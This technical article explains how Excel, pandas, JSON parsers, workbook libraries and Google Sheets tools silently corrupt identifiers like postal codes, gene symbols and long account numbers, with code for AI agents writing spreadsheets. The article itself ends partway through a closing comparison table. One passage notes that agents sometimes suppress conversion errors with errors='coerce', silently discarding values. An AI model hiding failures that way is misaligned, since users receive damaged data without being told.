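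If one table holds the correct identifier as text and another holds a damaged number, a lookup between them finds no match, and someone may notice the empty result. If both tables have lost the same digits, the lookup may return another customer's record, which is more dangerous because the result looks complete.

Excel can treat different long numbers as equal even if the file stores them correctly. According to GRID, Excel rounds numbers to 15 significant digits before comparing them, and functions such as COUNTIF do the same with numeric criteria. If a library writes the card numbers 4111111111111111 and 4111111111111112 as numbers, they are stored as different doubles, but Excel would report them as equal. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show the difference either, because Excel replaces a very small difference between large numbers with zero. In GRID's example, Excel calculates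 the difference between 2^53 − 9 and 2^53 − 10 as 0 instead of 1, although both numbers fit into doubles exactly.

A changed account number may also belong to somebody else. Card numbers have some protection because the last digit is a check digit calculated from the others, so a payment system would reject 4111111111111110, but many internal account numbers have no check digit.

### JSON numbers in tool calls

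An agent can lose digits while it prepares a tool call, before Excel is involved. A language model might write the account number in either of these forms:

`{"account": 348555896224571969}`

`{"account": "348555896224571969"}`

An 18-digit ID keeps all its digits in JSON, quoted or unquoted, because JSON is plain text and its specification sets no fixed precision for numbers. However, a program can change the digits of an unquoted ID when it parses the text. JavaScript's standard parser, for example, turns every JSON number into a double. JSONYard's *Why your JSON IDs are wrong*, an unsigned blog post, shows the parser changing 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992 without warning. A quoted ID remains a string and keeps its digits.

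Tool calls often pass through several programs. If the agent's client runs on JavaScript, it may parse the unquoted account number as 348555896224571970 and send that to the server that carries out the call. A server written in Python would then preserve the wrong number exactly, so checking the server's code would not reveal the fault.

Python's standard JSON parser keeps whole numbers of any length exact, but Go converts them to doubles by default, according to Chainlink's developer guide *Reading JSON output*. The guide also shows that jq, a command-line tool for filtering JSON, prints 16015286601757825753 correctly if a script only selects it, but produces 16015286601757825000 if the script adds zero to it. Chainlink's *JSON integer precision* adds that jq 1.6 and earlier change such numbers even without arithmetic. An agent that runs the same command on two computers with different jq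 versions could therefore get different account numbers. A library can also convert account numbers to doubles when it reads a file, for instance because one value in the column is missing.

This problem is much older than AI agents. Twitter's identifiers outgrew 32 bits, and the new 64-bit numbers lost digits in programs that stored them as doubles. As Jevko's *Large numbers in JSON* (2022) describes, Twitter then changed its API to return each identifier twice, as a number called `id` and as a string called `id_str`, and told developers to use the string. Later versions of the API return large integers as strings by default. An agent that reads the older format and picks `id`, the more obvious name, can still get the wrong digits.

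### Reports from agent software

Users have reported changed integers in several agent products, but some of these reports concern only what the screen showed. The agent may still write the correct number to the sheet if only the display is wrong, but the sheet will be wrong if the data itself has changed.

*JavaScript runtime has an off-by-one bug* (Bhayani, 2025) describes running `echo 348555896224571969`, a command that prints its input, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code showed 348555896224571970, the same result that JavaScript gives. The echo command handles its input as text, so the change must have happened elsewhere, and Bhayani places it in the part of the program that displays output. That part may parse output as JSON to lay it out neatly. A number on its own is valid JSON, and parsing it would change it in exactly this way, although Bhayani does not trace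 the cause that far.

Bhayani also does not establish which number the language model received. One way to find out would be to save the command's output to a file and have a script compare it with the correct string. The script should print only "true" or "false", since the display could alter any printed digits.

The evidence for a pure display error is stronger for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. A user of version 0.5.1 passed integers above JavaScript's safe range to a Python function. The function received the correct values, but OpenAI's trace viewer, a web page that records what an agent did, showed different numbers for both function inputs and outputs.

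The same user mentioned a bug in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) that loses integer precision in function calls. If the description is right, this is a data error, because the function itself would receive the wrong number. The mention is second-hand and gives no values or cause, but Google's documentation makes such an error plausible. According to Google Cloud's *Function calling reference*, Gemini models return the arguments of a function call in a format called Struct. Google's write tool for Sheets uses the same format, and Google's *MCP Tools Reference* warns that Struct's number field cannot represent large 64-bit integers. This does not prove that Struct caused the ADK bug, and it is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since fixed these problems.

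Huawei Cloud's *如何让MCP工具支持高精度数字参数?* ("How can MCP tools support high-precision number parameters?"), a help page updated in May 2026, explains that Huawei's coding agent, CodeArts, has no special handling for long numbers. Numbers outside the safe range lose precision when the agent interprets JSON, so a tool may not get the value the user entered. This is the best supported of these cases because Huawei itself describes the cause and gives a remedy.

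These are individual reports, so they show that the fault occurs in agent software but not how often. Even a display error can reach a spreadsheet if someone copies the account number from the agent's window into a cell. It can also lead someone checking the finished sheet against the window to replace a correct value with the wrong one.

### Declaring identifiers as strings

The remedy is to declare identifiers as strings in the tool's schema, the description that lists a tool's arguments and their types. A language model uses the schema to write its call, so this type tells it to put the account number in quotation marks. The entry might look like this:

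`"account": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{18}$"}`

The pattern requires exactly 18 digits. A server that enforces it will reject 3.48556E+17 or a number with a missing digit, but it will accept 348555896224571970, a changed value that still has 18 digits. The string type therefore has to prevent that change.

*MCP Tool Catalog* documents a server that lets agents use the chat service Discord. The server applies this rule by taking a channel's 19-digit identifier as a string and the number of messages to delete, from 1 to 100, as an integer. The same distinction applies to identifiers and quantities in a spreadsheet.

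If a write tool accepts any kind of cell value, as Google's does, its schema alone cannot ensure that the model sends identifiers as strings. The model's instructions should therefore require it to send every identifier as a string.

The value has to be a string from the start. If a client parses the account number as a double, converting it back to text produces "348555896224571970", which has the wrong digits. A server that silently converts numbers to strings can therefore hide the error, so it is safer for the server to reject a number wherever the schema requires a string.

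Some receiving programs accept identifiers only as numbers. In *Number too large to display*, a thread on the forum of the workflow program n8n, a user tried to send the identifier 346407493004428575 to another service, but n8n changed it to 346407493004428540. Sending a string failed because the service accepted only an integer. BigInt, JavaScript's type for long integers, failed because n8n could not write it as JSON. A script in a language that keeps long integers exact, such as Python, can send the request instead. For incoming data, JSONYard recommends a JavaScript parser that supports BigInt.

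Even declaring an identifier as a string may not always protect it. *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations*, a bug report from January 2026, concerns FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers. A tool declared its task identifier as a string, but "3400e37e-b251-49d9-91b0-f8dd8602ff7e" arrived as "3.4e+40". Some program had apparently read the first characters, 3400e37, as 3,400 × 10^37, much as Excel does with digits around an E, and dropped the rest. Another identifier, beginning with 58aa, arrived as "58".

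The report attributes the error to FastMCP, but its explanation of which code is responsible is a guess, and the fault may lie elsewhere. Python's ordinary number conversion would raise an error on "58aa", whereas a common JavaScript function, `parseFloat`, reads the 58 and ignores the rest. The call came from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so the identifier may have changed before it reached the Python server. Logging the raw message that the server receives would show which program was responsible.

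Tests need values that would reveal lost digits. Huawei's help page uses 1000000000000000000 as its sample value, but a double can store this number exactly, so it would arrive intact even without the remedy. Chainlink warns against testing with round numbers for this reason. The card number 4111111111111111 reveals Excel's limit but is unsuitable for testing JSON because it is below 2^53. The account number 348555896224571969 reveals both problems. The test should keep the expected value in quotation marks. JSONYard points out that a JavaScript test with an unquoted number rounds its own expected value and can pass even though the digits have changed.

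## Reading the source without letting the software guess types

Declaring an account number as a string in a tool call helps only if the agent still has the right digits. Agents often load tables with the Python library pandas, whose `read_csv` function guesses each column's type unless the code specifies it.

Suppose a file called customers.csv holds the test record under a header row. (Without a header row, pandas would by default take the record itself for the column names.) With default settings, version 3.1, released in October 2026, should read the record like this:

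| Column | Text in the file | Type in pandas | Value in pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| postal_code | 02134 | int64 | 2134 |
| gene | SEPT2 | str | SEPT2 |
| clone | 2310009E13 | float64 | 2.310009e+19 |
| account | 348555896224571969 | int64 | 348555896224571969 |
| date | 03/04/2026 | str | 03/04/2026 |
| amount | 1.234 | float64 | 1.234 |

Here int64 is a 64-bit whole number, float64 is a double and str is text. pandas damages two of the six values, the postal code and the clone identifier. The account number stays intact because an int64 can hold whole numbers up to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 exactly.

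The gene symbol survives because, according to pandas, `read_csv` leaves dates as text unless the code specifies that they should be parsed. If a gene list that went through `read_csv` contains 2-Sep, the conversion probably happened in another step, for example when somebody opened the agent's CSV output in Excel. The library's JSON reader has converted text to dates more readily. Before version 3.1, it could turn strings such as "Jan" and "1st" into dates in the year 1, according to pandas' *What’s new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)* (2026).

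### How pandas chooses a column's type

Excel assigns a type to each cell separately, whereas pandas looks for one type that fits the whole column. *How pandas infers data types when parsing CSV files* explains that pandas tries whole numbers first, then floating point, then true or false, and finally text. The source code of an older version, 2.0.3, available on the package host Gemfury, does this in a short loop. If any value in the column fails to convert to a whole number, pandas tries the column again as floating point, and so on down to text, which always fits.

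pandas first tries to read a column as integers, and a column of US postal codes passes because 02134 is a valid way to write 2134. The clone identifier 2310009E13 fails that attempt at the letter E, but then passes as a floating-point number because it is valid scientific notation. pandas gives no warning in either case.

Since every value has to fit the guessed type, a single non-numeric value can keep the whole column as text. If the file also lists a customer in Ottawa with the postal code K1A 0B1, 02134 keeps its zero. An agent could test a script on this file in January, get correct postal codes, and then lose the leading zeros in February because that month's file has no Canadian customer.

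Clone identifiers are safer in pandas than in Excel for the same reason. A full catalogue contains identifiers with letters other than E, such as 2310009A13, so pandas keeps the whole column as text. Small files and filtered lists are riskier because they may contain only identifiers with an E. If an agent saves only the samples from row E of a laboratory plate and reads that file again, every value has the form 11E9, and pandas turns the column into numbers.

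Software that guesses types can preserve very long numbers better than moderately long ones. Gemfury's *test ints*, a copy of part of the pandas test suite, includes a test with 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, which is one more than the largest whole number that 64 bits can hold. The test passes only if pandas keeps the number as text.

In large files, the software may guess a type separately for each part of a column. pandas' *IO tools (text, CSV, HDF5, …)* gives an example of a column with a million whole numbers and the letters "a" and "b" in the middle. pandas read the file in pieces and guessed a type for each piece, so the column ended up with 737,858 numbers and 262,144 strings. All but two of the strings were numbers from the same piece as the letters. In a column of postal codes, the codes in that piece would keep their leading zeros and the rest would lose them.

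According to the reference for version 3.2, which is still in development, pandas reads the column again in one pass if it infers different types for different pieces. It can't do this when the data arrives through a pipe from another program, so a column may still end up with mixed types. Specifying the column's type in the code avoids the problem.

### How one blank turns whole numbers into decimals

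If a column of whole numbers contains a blank, pandas converts the entire column to floating point, because the ordinary int64 type can't represent a missing value and float64 can. In a small example file from notebook.community's *pandas read csv dtype*, a column that contains 100, a blank and 300 becomes 100.0, NaN and 300.0, where NaN ("not a number") marks the missing value.

If one customer has no postal code, 02134 becomes 2134.0. Converting the column back to text gives "2134.0". An agent might try to restore the leading zero by padding each code to five characters, but "2134.0" already has six, so the padding does nothing.

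Account numbers are damaged more, because a double can't hold all 18 digits. A blank anywhere in the column changes 348555896224571969 to 348555896224571968. Filling the blank and converting the column back to whole numbers removes the decimal point but leaves the wrong last digit. The account number in the table at the start of this section is intact only because its column has no blanks.

pandas also offers whole-number types that can hold missing values. Setting `dtype_backend="numpy_nullable"` selects them for every suitable column, which avoids the decimal point. It doesn't help the postal code, because 02134 still becomes the number 2134.

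### Text that pandas takes for a missing value

pandas treats certain strings as missing even when they are real data. The list in Gemfury's copy of version 2.0.3 contains the empty field and 18 other entries, including NA, N/A, NULL, null, nan and None.

NA is also the country code for Namibia, so the country of a customer there can be read as missing. If a form asks about allergies, the answer "None" looks the same as no answer. The match is case-sensitive, so the surname Null survives but NULL does not, and a table of chemical elements keeps Na for sodium. By default, pandas writes missing values to a workbook as empty cells, so the finished sheet doesn't show whether the source contained a word or a blank.

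These markers can also cause the decimal problem. If one row of the account column contains "N/A" and the rest contain numbers, pandas treats the "N/A" as missing and converts the column to floating point, which changes the last digits of the other account numbers. If the row contained "unknown" instead, the column would stay text and every account number would be unchanged.

Setting `dtype=str` in pandas keeps the leading zero in 02134, but pandas still converts recognised markers such as NA, Namibia's country code, to missing values. Keeping them as text also requires `keep_default_na=False`.

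### Reading everything as text

The safest way to read the file is to load every column as text and then convert only the columns that hold quantities or dates:

```python
import pandas as pd

raw = pd.read_csv("customers.csv", dtype=str, keep_default_na=False)
data = raw.copy()
data["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(data["amount"])
data["date"] = pd.to_datetime(data["date"], format="%d/%m/%Y")
```

After the second line of this script, all six values of the test record are strings with exactly the characters in the file. The next line makes a working copy, so `raw` remains available for comparison. The last two lines convert the amount and the date. Someone who knows the file has to supply the date format, because 03/04/2026 is a valid date whether the day or the month comes first.

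If the amount column contains a word, `to_numeric` stops with an error, which is useful because someone then has to decide what the word means. Agents sometimes get past such errors with `errors="coerce"`, which silently replaces everything that isn't a number with a missing value. In an example from pandas' guide, a column with 1, 2, 'A' and 4.22 keeps its three numbers and loses the 'A'.

If N/A means "missing" in the amount column, `na_values={"amount": ["N/A"]}` applies that rule to that column alone, so the country column keeps its NA.

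The agent should also leave customers.csv unchanged and write its results to a new file. The table `raw` disappears when the script ends, and it doesn't record everything about the file, such as which fields had quotation marks.

### Older code and newer versions

An agent may write pandas code that was safe in an earlier version but no longer is. Three changes in version 3.1 affect identifiers.

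The pandas type `category`, which stores each distinct value once to save memory, used to keep postal codes as text. Version 3.1 guesses whether the categories are numbers, and the pandas project warns that zero-padded account numbers and zip codes now lose their leading zeros. Code that needs categories should first read the column as text, then convert it.

Another common way to protect a column was to pass its values through Python's `str` function, with `converters={"country": str}`. In earlier versions of pandas, this also left NA and empty fields unchanged under the default reading engine. Version 3.1 applies the missing-value markers after the conversion, so the same code now reads Namibia's country code, NA, as a missing value unless it also sets `keep_default_na=False`.

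The third change, in version 3.1, fixes a problem with the optional PyArrow engine. Earlier versions guessed the types and dropped leading zeros before applying `dtype=str`. When the code sets a single type for the whole table, as above, the fix also needs PyArrow 25.0 or newer. The default engine reads the text directly.

Checks on column types may need updating too. Text columns in pandas used to have the type `object`, but since version 3.0 they have had the type `str`, according to its *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026). A script that looks for `object` to confirm that a postal code column is text will now reject a correct column.

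### What reading as text costs

Someone has to decide which columns to convert, which takes time in a table with 200 columns. Until the code converts them, numbers are stored as text, so "10" sorts before "9", and adding "1.50" to "2.25" gives "1.502.25". Blanks are empty strings instead of missing values, so a count of missing postal codes returns zero even if half are absent. The code has to count empty strings instead.

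Text usually takes more memory than numbers, which need eight bytes each in an int64 or float64 column. It isn't necessarily slower to read, because guessing types also takes time. *How pandas infers data types when parsing CSV files* describes a test on an older version of pandas in which splitting a file of ten million rows into fields took 1.2 seconds and converting the types took 7.7 seconds. The column contained malformed data and was still stored as `object` after the conversion.

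An agent has to repeat these precautions each time it reads a CSV file. If it saves `raw` as a new CSV file between two steps, the file contains 02134, but the next `read_csv` with default settings removes the leading zero. Parquet, a file format that records each column's type, is a better choice for intermediate results.

### Other libraries

Other tools also guess types, but they don't all damage the same values. The table compares the usual defaults of pandas with those of Polars, another Python library; DuckDB, a database that can query CSV files directly; and two packages for the statistical language R.

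| Reader | Rows used for the guess | 02134 | NA in a text column | Settings that keep text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas | all, sometimes in pieces | 2134 | missing | `dtype=str, keep_default_na=False` |
| Polars | first 100 | 2134 | NA | `infer_schema=False` |
| DuckDB | sample of 20,480 | 2134 | NA | `all_varchar=true` |
| readr (R) | up to 1,000 | 02134 | missing | `col_types = cols(.default = "c"), na = character()` |
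| data.table (R) | sample from across the file | 2134 | missing | `colClasses = "character", na.strings = NULL` |

readr is the only one that treats a leading zero as a sign of text. This protection depends on the rows it examines. If none of them has a leading zero, readr makes the column numeric, and 02134 loses its zero when it appears elsewhere in the file.

readr also reads whole numbers as doubles by default, which changes the last digit of the account number even without a blank. The other readers have 64-bit whole numbers, and in Polars, DuckDB and data.table a blank does not force a column of them into floating point. All five read 2310009E13 as a number if nothing else in the column prevents it.

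Polars and DuckDB normally stop with an error if a later value doesn't fit the type they guessed. This catches a Canadian postal code such as K1A 0B1 after thousands of US ones, but not 02134, which fits a numeric column. DuckDB can also read 03/04/2026 as a date without a specified order for day and month, so reading dates as text matters more with DuckDB.

### Reading from a workbook

A workbook records the type of each cell, but reading one can still cause problems, such as losing a leading zero that exists only in the number format. A cell that stores 2134 with the format 00000 displays 02134, but openpyxl returns 2134. Reading the column as text gives "2134", still without the zero.

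openpyxl does make the number format available separately, as `cell.number_format`. An agent that finds 00000 there can pad the number to five digits and so recover the text that the user sees. The padding is wrong for codes that never had five digits, such as Copenhagen's 2100.

The second problem affects identifiers that the workbook stores correctly. According to pandas, its `read_excel` function for workbooks uses the same text parser as some of its functions for text files. If every cell in a column contains a string of digits, pandas may convert the strings to numbers, even though the workbook marks them as text. It also treats strings that match its missing-value markers as missing data. Reading a workbook therefore also requires `dtype=str` and `keep_default_na=False`.

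Language models often receive only a text version of a spreadsheet. In *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about 24 synthetic investment workbooks, using openpyxl to turn each workbook into comma-separated text. Their program converted each cell's stored value to a Python string and ignored the number format. They chose this method because they believe most people give spreadsheets to language models this way.

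The table applies their rules to a few cells. The amount is their own example.

| What Excel shows | What the cell holds | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 02134 | the text 02134 | 02134 |
| 02134 | the number 2134, with format 00000 | 2134 |
| 2-Sep | the number 46267, with a date format | 2026-09-02 00:00:00 |
| 3/4/2026 | the number 46085, with a date format | 2026-03-04 00:00:00 |
| $1.2M | the number 1200000, with a currency format | 1200000.0 |

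The conversion makes some errors easier to notice. A full date and time stands out more than 2-Sep does in a column of gene symbols. The date 2026-03-04 shows which day Excel stored, but not whether the author meant that day.

It also hides the difference between text and numbers. The program adds quotation marks only where a value contains something like a comma or a line break, so the text "2134" and the number 2134 look identical. A model that has only this version of the sheet can't tell whether a column of identifiers is stored as text. An agent that can run code should check the type and number format of the cells directly.

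Formulas can also cause data loss. Ravnik and colleagues used an openpyxl mode that returns a formula's last saved result. For a gene symbol protected as `="SEPT2"`, this mode returns SEPT2, while the default mode returns the formula. But if a library wrote the formula and no spreadsheet program has calculated it yet, there is no saved result, and the model receives an empty cell.

FinSheet-Bench scores do not measure how often any of this damages identifiers. The questions are about company names, dates and financial figures, and the scoring program can accept a number within 5 percent of the right answer. By that standard, an account number with its last three digits replaced by zeros would count as correct.

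## Choosing a write call that stores what it is given

An agent that reads customers.csv as text gets the string "02134" with its leading zero. A typed write stores that string unchanged, but entry parsing treats it as if a person had entered it by hand and converts it to the number 2134.

Libraries that create workbook files normally store each value as the type the code specifies. A running copy of Excel parses the strings that most add-in code sends it. Google Sheets can do either.

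### Writing a workbook file

In its source code, the Python library openpyxl sets a cell's type from the type of the Python value, so a number produces a numeric cell and a string usually produces a text cell. The exceptions are strings that begin with an equals sign, which become formulas, and strings that match one of Excel's error codes, such as #N/A, which become errors. Neither exception applies to the four identifiers in the test record, so they stay text, even after someone opens the workbook in Excel.

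Early versions of openpyxl guessed the type of each value. In *unwanted conversion from string to numeric*, robfelty described a cell that received "0900" and stored the number 900. Setting the cell's type to string afterwards produced "900", because the leading zero was already lost. According to its release notes, openpyxl turned this guessing off by default in version 2.0.0, in May 2014, and marked the feature for removal in 2018.

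XlsxWriter, another Python library, creates workbooks but can't read them. According to *The Worksheet Class*, its general `write` method passes numbers to `write_number` and most strings to `write_string`, but turns strings that begin with an equals sign into formulas and web addresses into hyperlinks. A phone number string such as +442079460000 stays text, although Excel would convert it to a number if someone typed it.

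The `strings_to_numbers` option removes this protection. According to XlsxWriter's *The Workbook Class*, the option is off by default and converts strings with Python's `float()` where possible. If an agent turns it on, 02134 becomes 2134, 2310009E13 becomes 2.310009 × 10^19, and the account number loses digits. SEPT2 stays text because `float()` rejects it. `float()` also accepts underscores between digits, so the part number 12_34 would become 1234, although Excel itself doesn't convert it.

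According to a copy of its release notes on PyUp, XlsxWriter converted strings that look like numbers into numbers by default until the release after 0.3.6. The conversion is still available as an option because it prevents Excel's "Number stored as text" warning. An agent might turn it on to remove the green warning triangles from a column of postal codes, and so damage every identifier in the workbook that looks like a number. XlsxWriter's `ignore_errors` method is a better choice because it hides the triangles in a chosen range without changing the values.

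For identifier columns, an agent can call `write_string` directly, which skips the checks for formulas and links. The check for links matters in long tables because Excel allows only 65,530 links per worksheet, and `write_url` returns an error code beyond that limit. If a table identifies 70,000 researchers by web address and the agent ignores the error code, the last 4,470 addresses could be missing.

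XlsxWriter converts every number to a double, including Python `Decimal` values, which programmers often use to keep exact digits. An account number held as a `Decimal` can therefore change when it is written to the workbook.

Both libraries stop with an error if they receive a type they can't handle. XlsxWriter's documentation gives the example of a UUID, a 128-bit identifier that Python can hold as its own type. To write one, the agent has to supply a function that turns it into a string, which takes a few more lines of code but avoids an automatic conversion.

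pandas writes workbooks with its `to_excel` method, which hands the values to XlsxWriter or openpyxl. A column that the agent read with `dtype=str` should therefore arrive as text, and an int64 column as numbers. pandas uses XlsxWriter if it is installed and openpyxl otherwise, so the same script can produce hyperlinks on one computer and plain text on another. Naming the library in the `engine` argument avoids the difference.

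### Protecting text cells from later edits

A text cell with Excel's default format, General, is safe only until someone edits it. If a user double-clicks a cell that contains the text 02134 and presses Enter without changing anything, Excel treats the contents as a new entry and drops the zero. Using find and replace to remove the hyphens from a column of product codes can likewise turn 00-4 into the number 4.

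The Text format prevents both conversions, so the agent should apply it as well as writing strings. With openpyxl, the code could look like this:

```python
from openpyxl import Workbook

wb = Workbook()
ws = wb.active
ws.append(["02134", "SEPT2", "2310009E13", "348555896224571969", 1.234])
for cell in ws[1][:4]:
    cell.number_format = "@"
wb.save("customers.xlsx")
```

The amount, unlike the four identifiers, has no quotation marks, so it remains a number. The loop then applies the Text format to the first four cells only.

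If someone later types a formula into a cell with the Text format, Excel stores the formula as text instead of calculating it. A new column inserted next to these cells can inherit the format and have the same problem. The agent should therefore apply the Text format only to the identifier columns, not the whole sheet.

### A helper that guesses each cell's type

An agent may also use a ready-made script that decides the types itself. Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, comes with a spreadsheet skill file that includes the script `csv_to_xlsx.py`. According to Nous Research, the script infers whether each cell holds a whole number, a floating-point number, a boolean or an ISO-format date (such as 2026-03-04).

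SEPT2 fits none of these types, so it should stay text. The skill file has no rule for leading zeros, digits around an E or very long numbers. Python's `int("02134")` returns 2134, so a script that tries this conversion would lose the zero unless it first checked for one.

Because the script sets each cell's type separately, a column could also end up with mixed types. In a column of North American postal codes, K1A 0B1 would stay text while 90210 became a number.

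Hermes has safer ways to write the same data. Its script for creating workbooks reads a JSON file and passes JSON numbers and booleans through unchanged, and its editing script can append a row given as a JSON list, such as `[1,"x",true]`. In both cases, putting 02134 in quotation marks should keep it a string. The editing script can also set a single cell with an argument such as `B2=42`, but an agent should avoid this form for identifiers because it doesn't mark whether a value is text or a number, so the script has to infer the type.

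### Writing to an open Excel workbook

Add-ins control Excel through Office.js, Microsoft's JavaScript interface. They usually write to cells by setting a property called `values` to a grid of strings, numbers and booleans. Excel parses the strings as if someone had typed them. An add-in developer who asked on Stack Overflow how to make a column show 012 instead of 12 was told to apply the Text format to the cells before writing the values.

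The same problem affects text that looks like a date. If an add-in reads the text 04-09-01 from one cell and writes it to another cell formatted as General, Excel converts it to a date. Copying the first cell's number format to the second beforehand doesn't prevent this if that format is also General.

Microsoft's documentation barely covers this behaviour. *Excel.Range class* calls `values` the "raw values" of a range and mentions only that Excel interprets a value that starts with a plus, minus or equals sign as a formula. By that rule, +442079460000 could become a number without its plus sign. The page doesn't mention leading zeros or dates.

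However, one of the page's examples appears to rely on the conversion. It writes the number 42147 (23 May 2015) in a row labelled "Today" and the string "5/24" in a row labelled "Tomorrow", then subtracts one from the other. Excel can also convert text to a date during a subtraction, so the formula could work even if "5/24" were stored as text. But the example also gives both cells a date format, which would have no effect on a text cell. Because "5/24" has no year, Excel fills in the current one, so the difference was one day in 2015 but would be 4,019 days in 2026.

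A programmer or language model would probably first consult Microsoft's *Set and get range values, text, or formulas using the Excel JavaScript API*. Its examples write product names such as "Potato Chips" and ordinary quantities and prices, which Excel stores correctly, but it doesn't warn about identifiers. An agent following it would write 02134 with the same code and lose the leading zero.

The safe version needs one more line:

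```javascript
const cells = sheet.getRange("A2:D2");
cells.numberFormat = [["@", "@", "@", "@"]];
cells.values = [["02134", "SEPT2", "2310009E13", "348555896224571969"]];
await context.sync();
```

The order of the two assignments matters because applying the Text format doesn't restore strings that Excel has already converted. Microsoft's *Format numbers to keep leading zeros in Excel for the web* likewise advises users to apply the Text format before they type or paste. It also recommends the Number format for numbers with 12 or more digits. That format displays a 12-digit number in full, but the account number would still exceed Excel's 15-digit limit.

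A leading apostrophe also makes Excel keep an entry as text. In *how to prevent converting text string to number in office js*, kapmadusanka described an add-in that wrote the string 101.01, which became 101,01, with a European decimal comma. One reply suggested an apostrophe, as in '101.01, and another suggested setting the number format first. The apostrophe is useful when only a few cells in a column need to stay as text, but the agent has to add it to each value.

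The Office.js property `valuesAsJson` also gives each value an explicit type. In Microsoft's example, an add-in writes the number 32889 with a date format, and the cell displays 1/16/1990. The property also supports strings, so `{type: "String", basicValue: "02134"}` should write 02134 as a string. Microsoft doesn't specify on that page what happens to such a string in a cell with the General format, so an agent should test this before relying on it.

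### Whether Excel's conversion switches cover add-ins

Users can switch off four of Excel's conversions, but it is unclear whether this affects what an add-in writes. Microsoft doesn't mention add-ins when it lists where the conversions occur, and it describes the switches on another page as applying to "entering, pasting, or loading text".

When the switches reached all users in 2023, they didn't cover macros, although Microsoft had said a year earlier that it planned to cover them. Office.js code isn't a macro in the older sense, so this limitation may not apply to it. But one user who replied to Fifadra complained that even with every switch off, Excel converts data that other programs put straight into it. The user didn't name the programs or explain how they connect to Excel.

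An agent has little reason to depend on Excel's data conversion settings. Harkins notes in *How to Control Data Conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that a macro can't change them, and applying the Text format before writing works whatever the user has chosen.

### RAW and USER_ENTERED in Google Sheets

The Google Sheets API lets the caller choose how it treats written values. With `RAW`, Sheets stores the values as they are, without parsing them. With `USER_ENTERED`, numbers stay numbers, but Sheets may convert strings to numbers or dates by the same rules it applies to text typed into a cell. The API also defines an "unspecified" option, which callers must not use.

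`RAW` keeps identifiers such as 02134 and SEPT2 as text if the agent sends them as strings. It also keeps `=SUM(F2:F9)` as text, so a working formula requires `USER_ENTERED`. That option removes the leading zero from 02134 and probably converts SEPT2 to a date, since Abeysooriya and colleagues saw Google Sheets convert gene names that they typed or pasted.

Two MCP servers written by other developers use `USER_ENTERED` by default. Glama's *Update Spreadsheet Values*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes a tool from the company Every. The tool's instructions to the language model explain that formulas and dates work with `USER_ENTERED`, but they don't mention what happens to identifiers. Glama's *modify_sheet_values* describes a second tool with the same default. Two servers are too few to show what most MCP servers do.

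Some tools make the problem easier to avoid than others. Every's tool accepts numbers as well as strings, and one of its examples sends "Alice" and 30 together. An agent can therefore choose `RAW`, send the postal code as a string and the amount as a number, and both will be stored with the right type.

The second tool declares its values as a grid of strings. If the agent follows that declaration and chooses `RAW`, the amount 1.234 is stored as text. If it keeps `USER_ENTERED`, the postal code loses its leading zero. The option applies to the whole call, so the agent has to write identifiers in one call with `RAW` and amounts in another with `USER_ENTERED`. In the `USER_ENTERED` call, the spreadsheet's locale determines whether the period in 1.234 is a decimal point.

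### Google's own tools for agents

The `update_values` tool in Google's MCP server corresponds to the same method in the API but doesn't let the agent choose between `RAW` and `USER_ENTERED`. The server must use one of the two internally, but Google documents which types the tool accepts and not whether it parses strings.

The server also has a separate tool for formulas, `update_formulas`, but this doesn't settle whether `update_values` parses strings. If it did, it could write formulas itself, which would make a second tool unnecessary, but Google may have separated the tools only to make them easier for language models to use. An agent can find out by writing "02134" to an empty cell and checking whether the cell then holds text or a number.

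Null values can also leave wrong identifiers in a sheet, because the tool skips them and the cell keeps its previous contents. If an agent replaces last month's customers with this month's and sends null for a customer without a postal code, that customer ends up with the old customer's code. To empty the cell, the agent has to send an empty string.

A different tool on the same server, `update_spreadsheet`, avoids the uncertainty about parsing. It accepts a request called `updateCells`, in which each value names its type, according to Google:

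```json
{"updateCells": {
  "start": {"sheetId": 0, "rowIndex": 1, "columnIndex": 0},
  "rows": [{"values": [
    {"userEnteredValue": {"stringValue": "02134"}},
    {"userEnteredValue": {"numberValue": 1.234}}
  ]}],
  "fields": "userEnteredValue"
}}
```

The request writes the postal code as a string and the amount as a number in one call. The agent states the type of each value in the `userEnteredValue` field, unlike with the similarly named `USER_ENTERED` option. The `appendCells` request adds new rows in the same way. Both requests need more text per cell than `update_values`, so an agent may choose `update_values` for a large table.

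Another request, `pasteData`, takes a block of delimited text in which, as in a CSV file, nothing marks 02134 as a string. Google's description doesn't cover how the request assigns types, so `pasteData` is a poor choice for identifiers until someone has tested it.

### Giving someone a CSV file

A CSV file can pass every check the agent makes and still be damaged when the user opens it in Excel. An agent can protect the values by turning each one into a small formula, as Welsh and colleagues' tool does. In a CSV file, the protected postal code looks like this, because the format requires quotation marks around the field and doubles those inside it:

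`"=""02134"""`

Excel displays `="02134"` as 02134, but a database or a pandas script that reads the file will keep all eight characters. The protection also disappears if the user saves the file as CSV from Excel, because Excel writes only 02134 and the next person who opens the file will get 2134.

Before copying the protected values into a workbook, the agent should remove the formula from each one and write the plain string. Otherwise openpyxl and XlsxWriter will write formulas that they can't calculate.

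A leading apostrophe protects a value written through Office.js but becomes part of the value when an agent writes it with openpyxl. When a user types '02134, Excel hides the apostrophe. Aspose's *Preserve Single Quote Prefix of Cell Value or Range* explains that its library records the apostrophe as a property of the cell's style, called `quotePrefix`, and that applying an empty style removes it. The apostrophe is therefore not part of the stored value. If an agent writes "'02134" with openpyxl, however, the library stores all six characters as ordinary text, and a lookup for 02134 will fail.

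It is usually simpler to give the user an .xlsx file. If another program needs CSV, the agent can supply a plain CSV file for the program and a workbook for the user.

If the user has to open a CSV file in Excel, importing it is safer than double-clicking it. Someone who replied to Fifadra recommended starting with a blank workbook, choosing From Text/CSV on the Data menu and clicking Load. This method uses Power Query, and the user still has to mark identifier columns as text before loading.

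### What each method does to the test record

The first table gives the expected result when an agent sends each identifier as a string. A question mark means the result is likely but untested, and "unknown" means the result is unclear from the documentation. All other entries are based on documentation, published source code or a user's report.

| Method | 02134 | SEPT2 | 2310009E13 | 348555896224571969 |
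|---|---|---|---|---|
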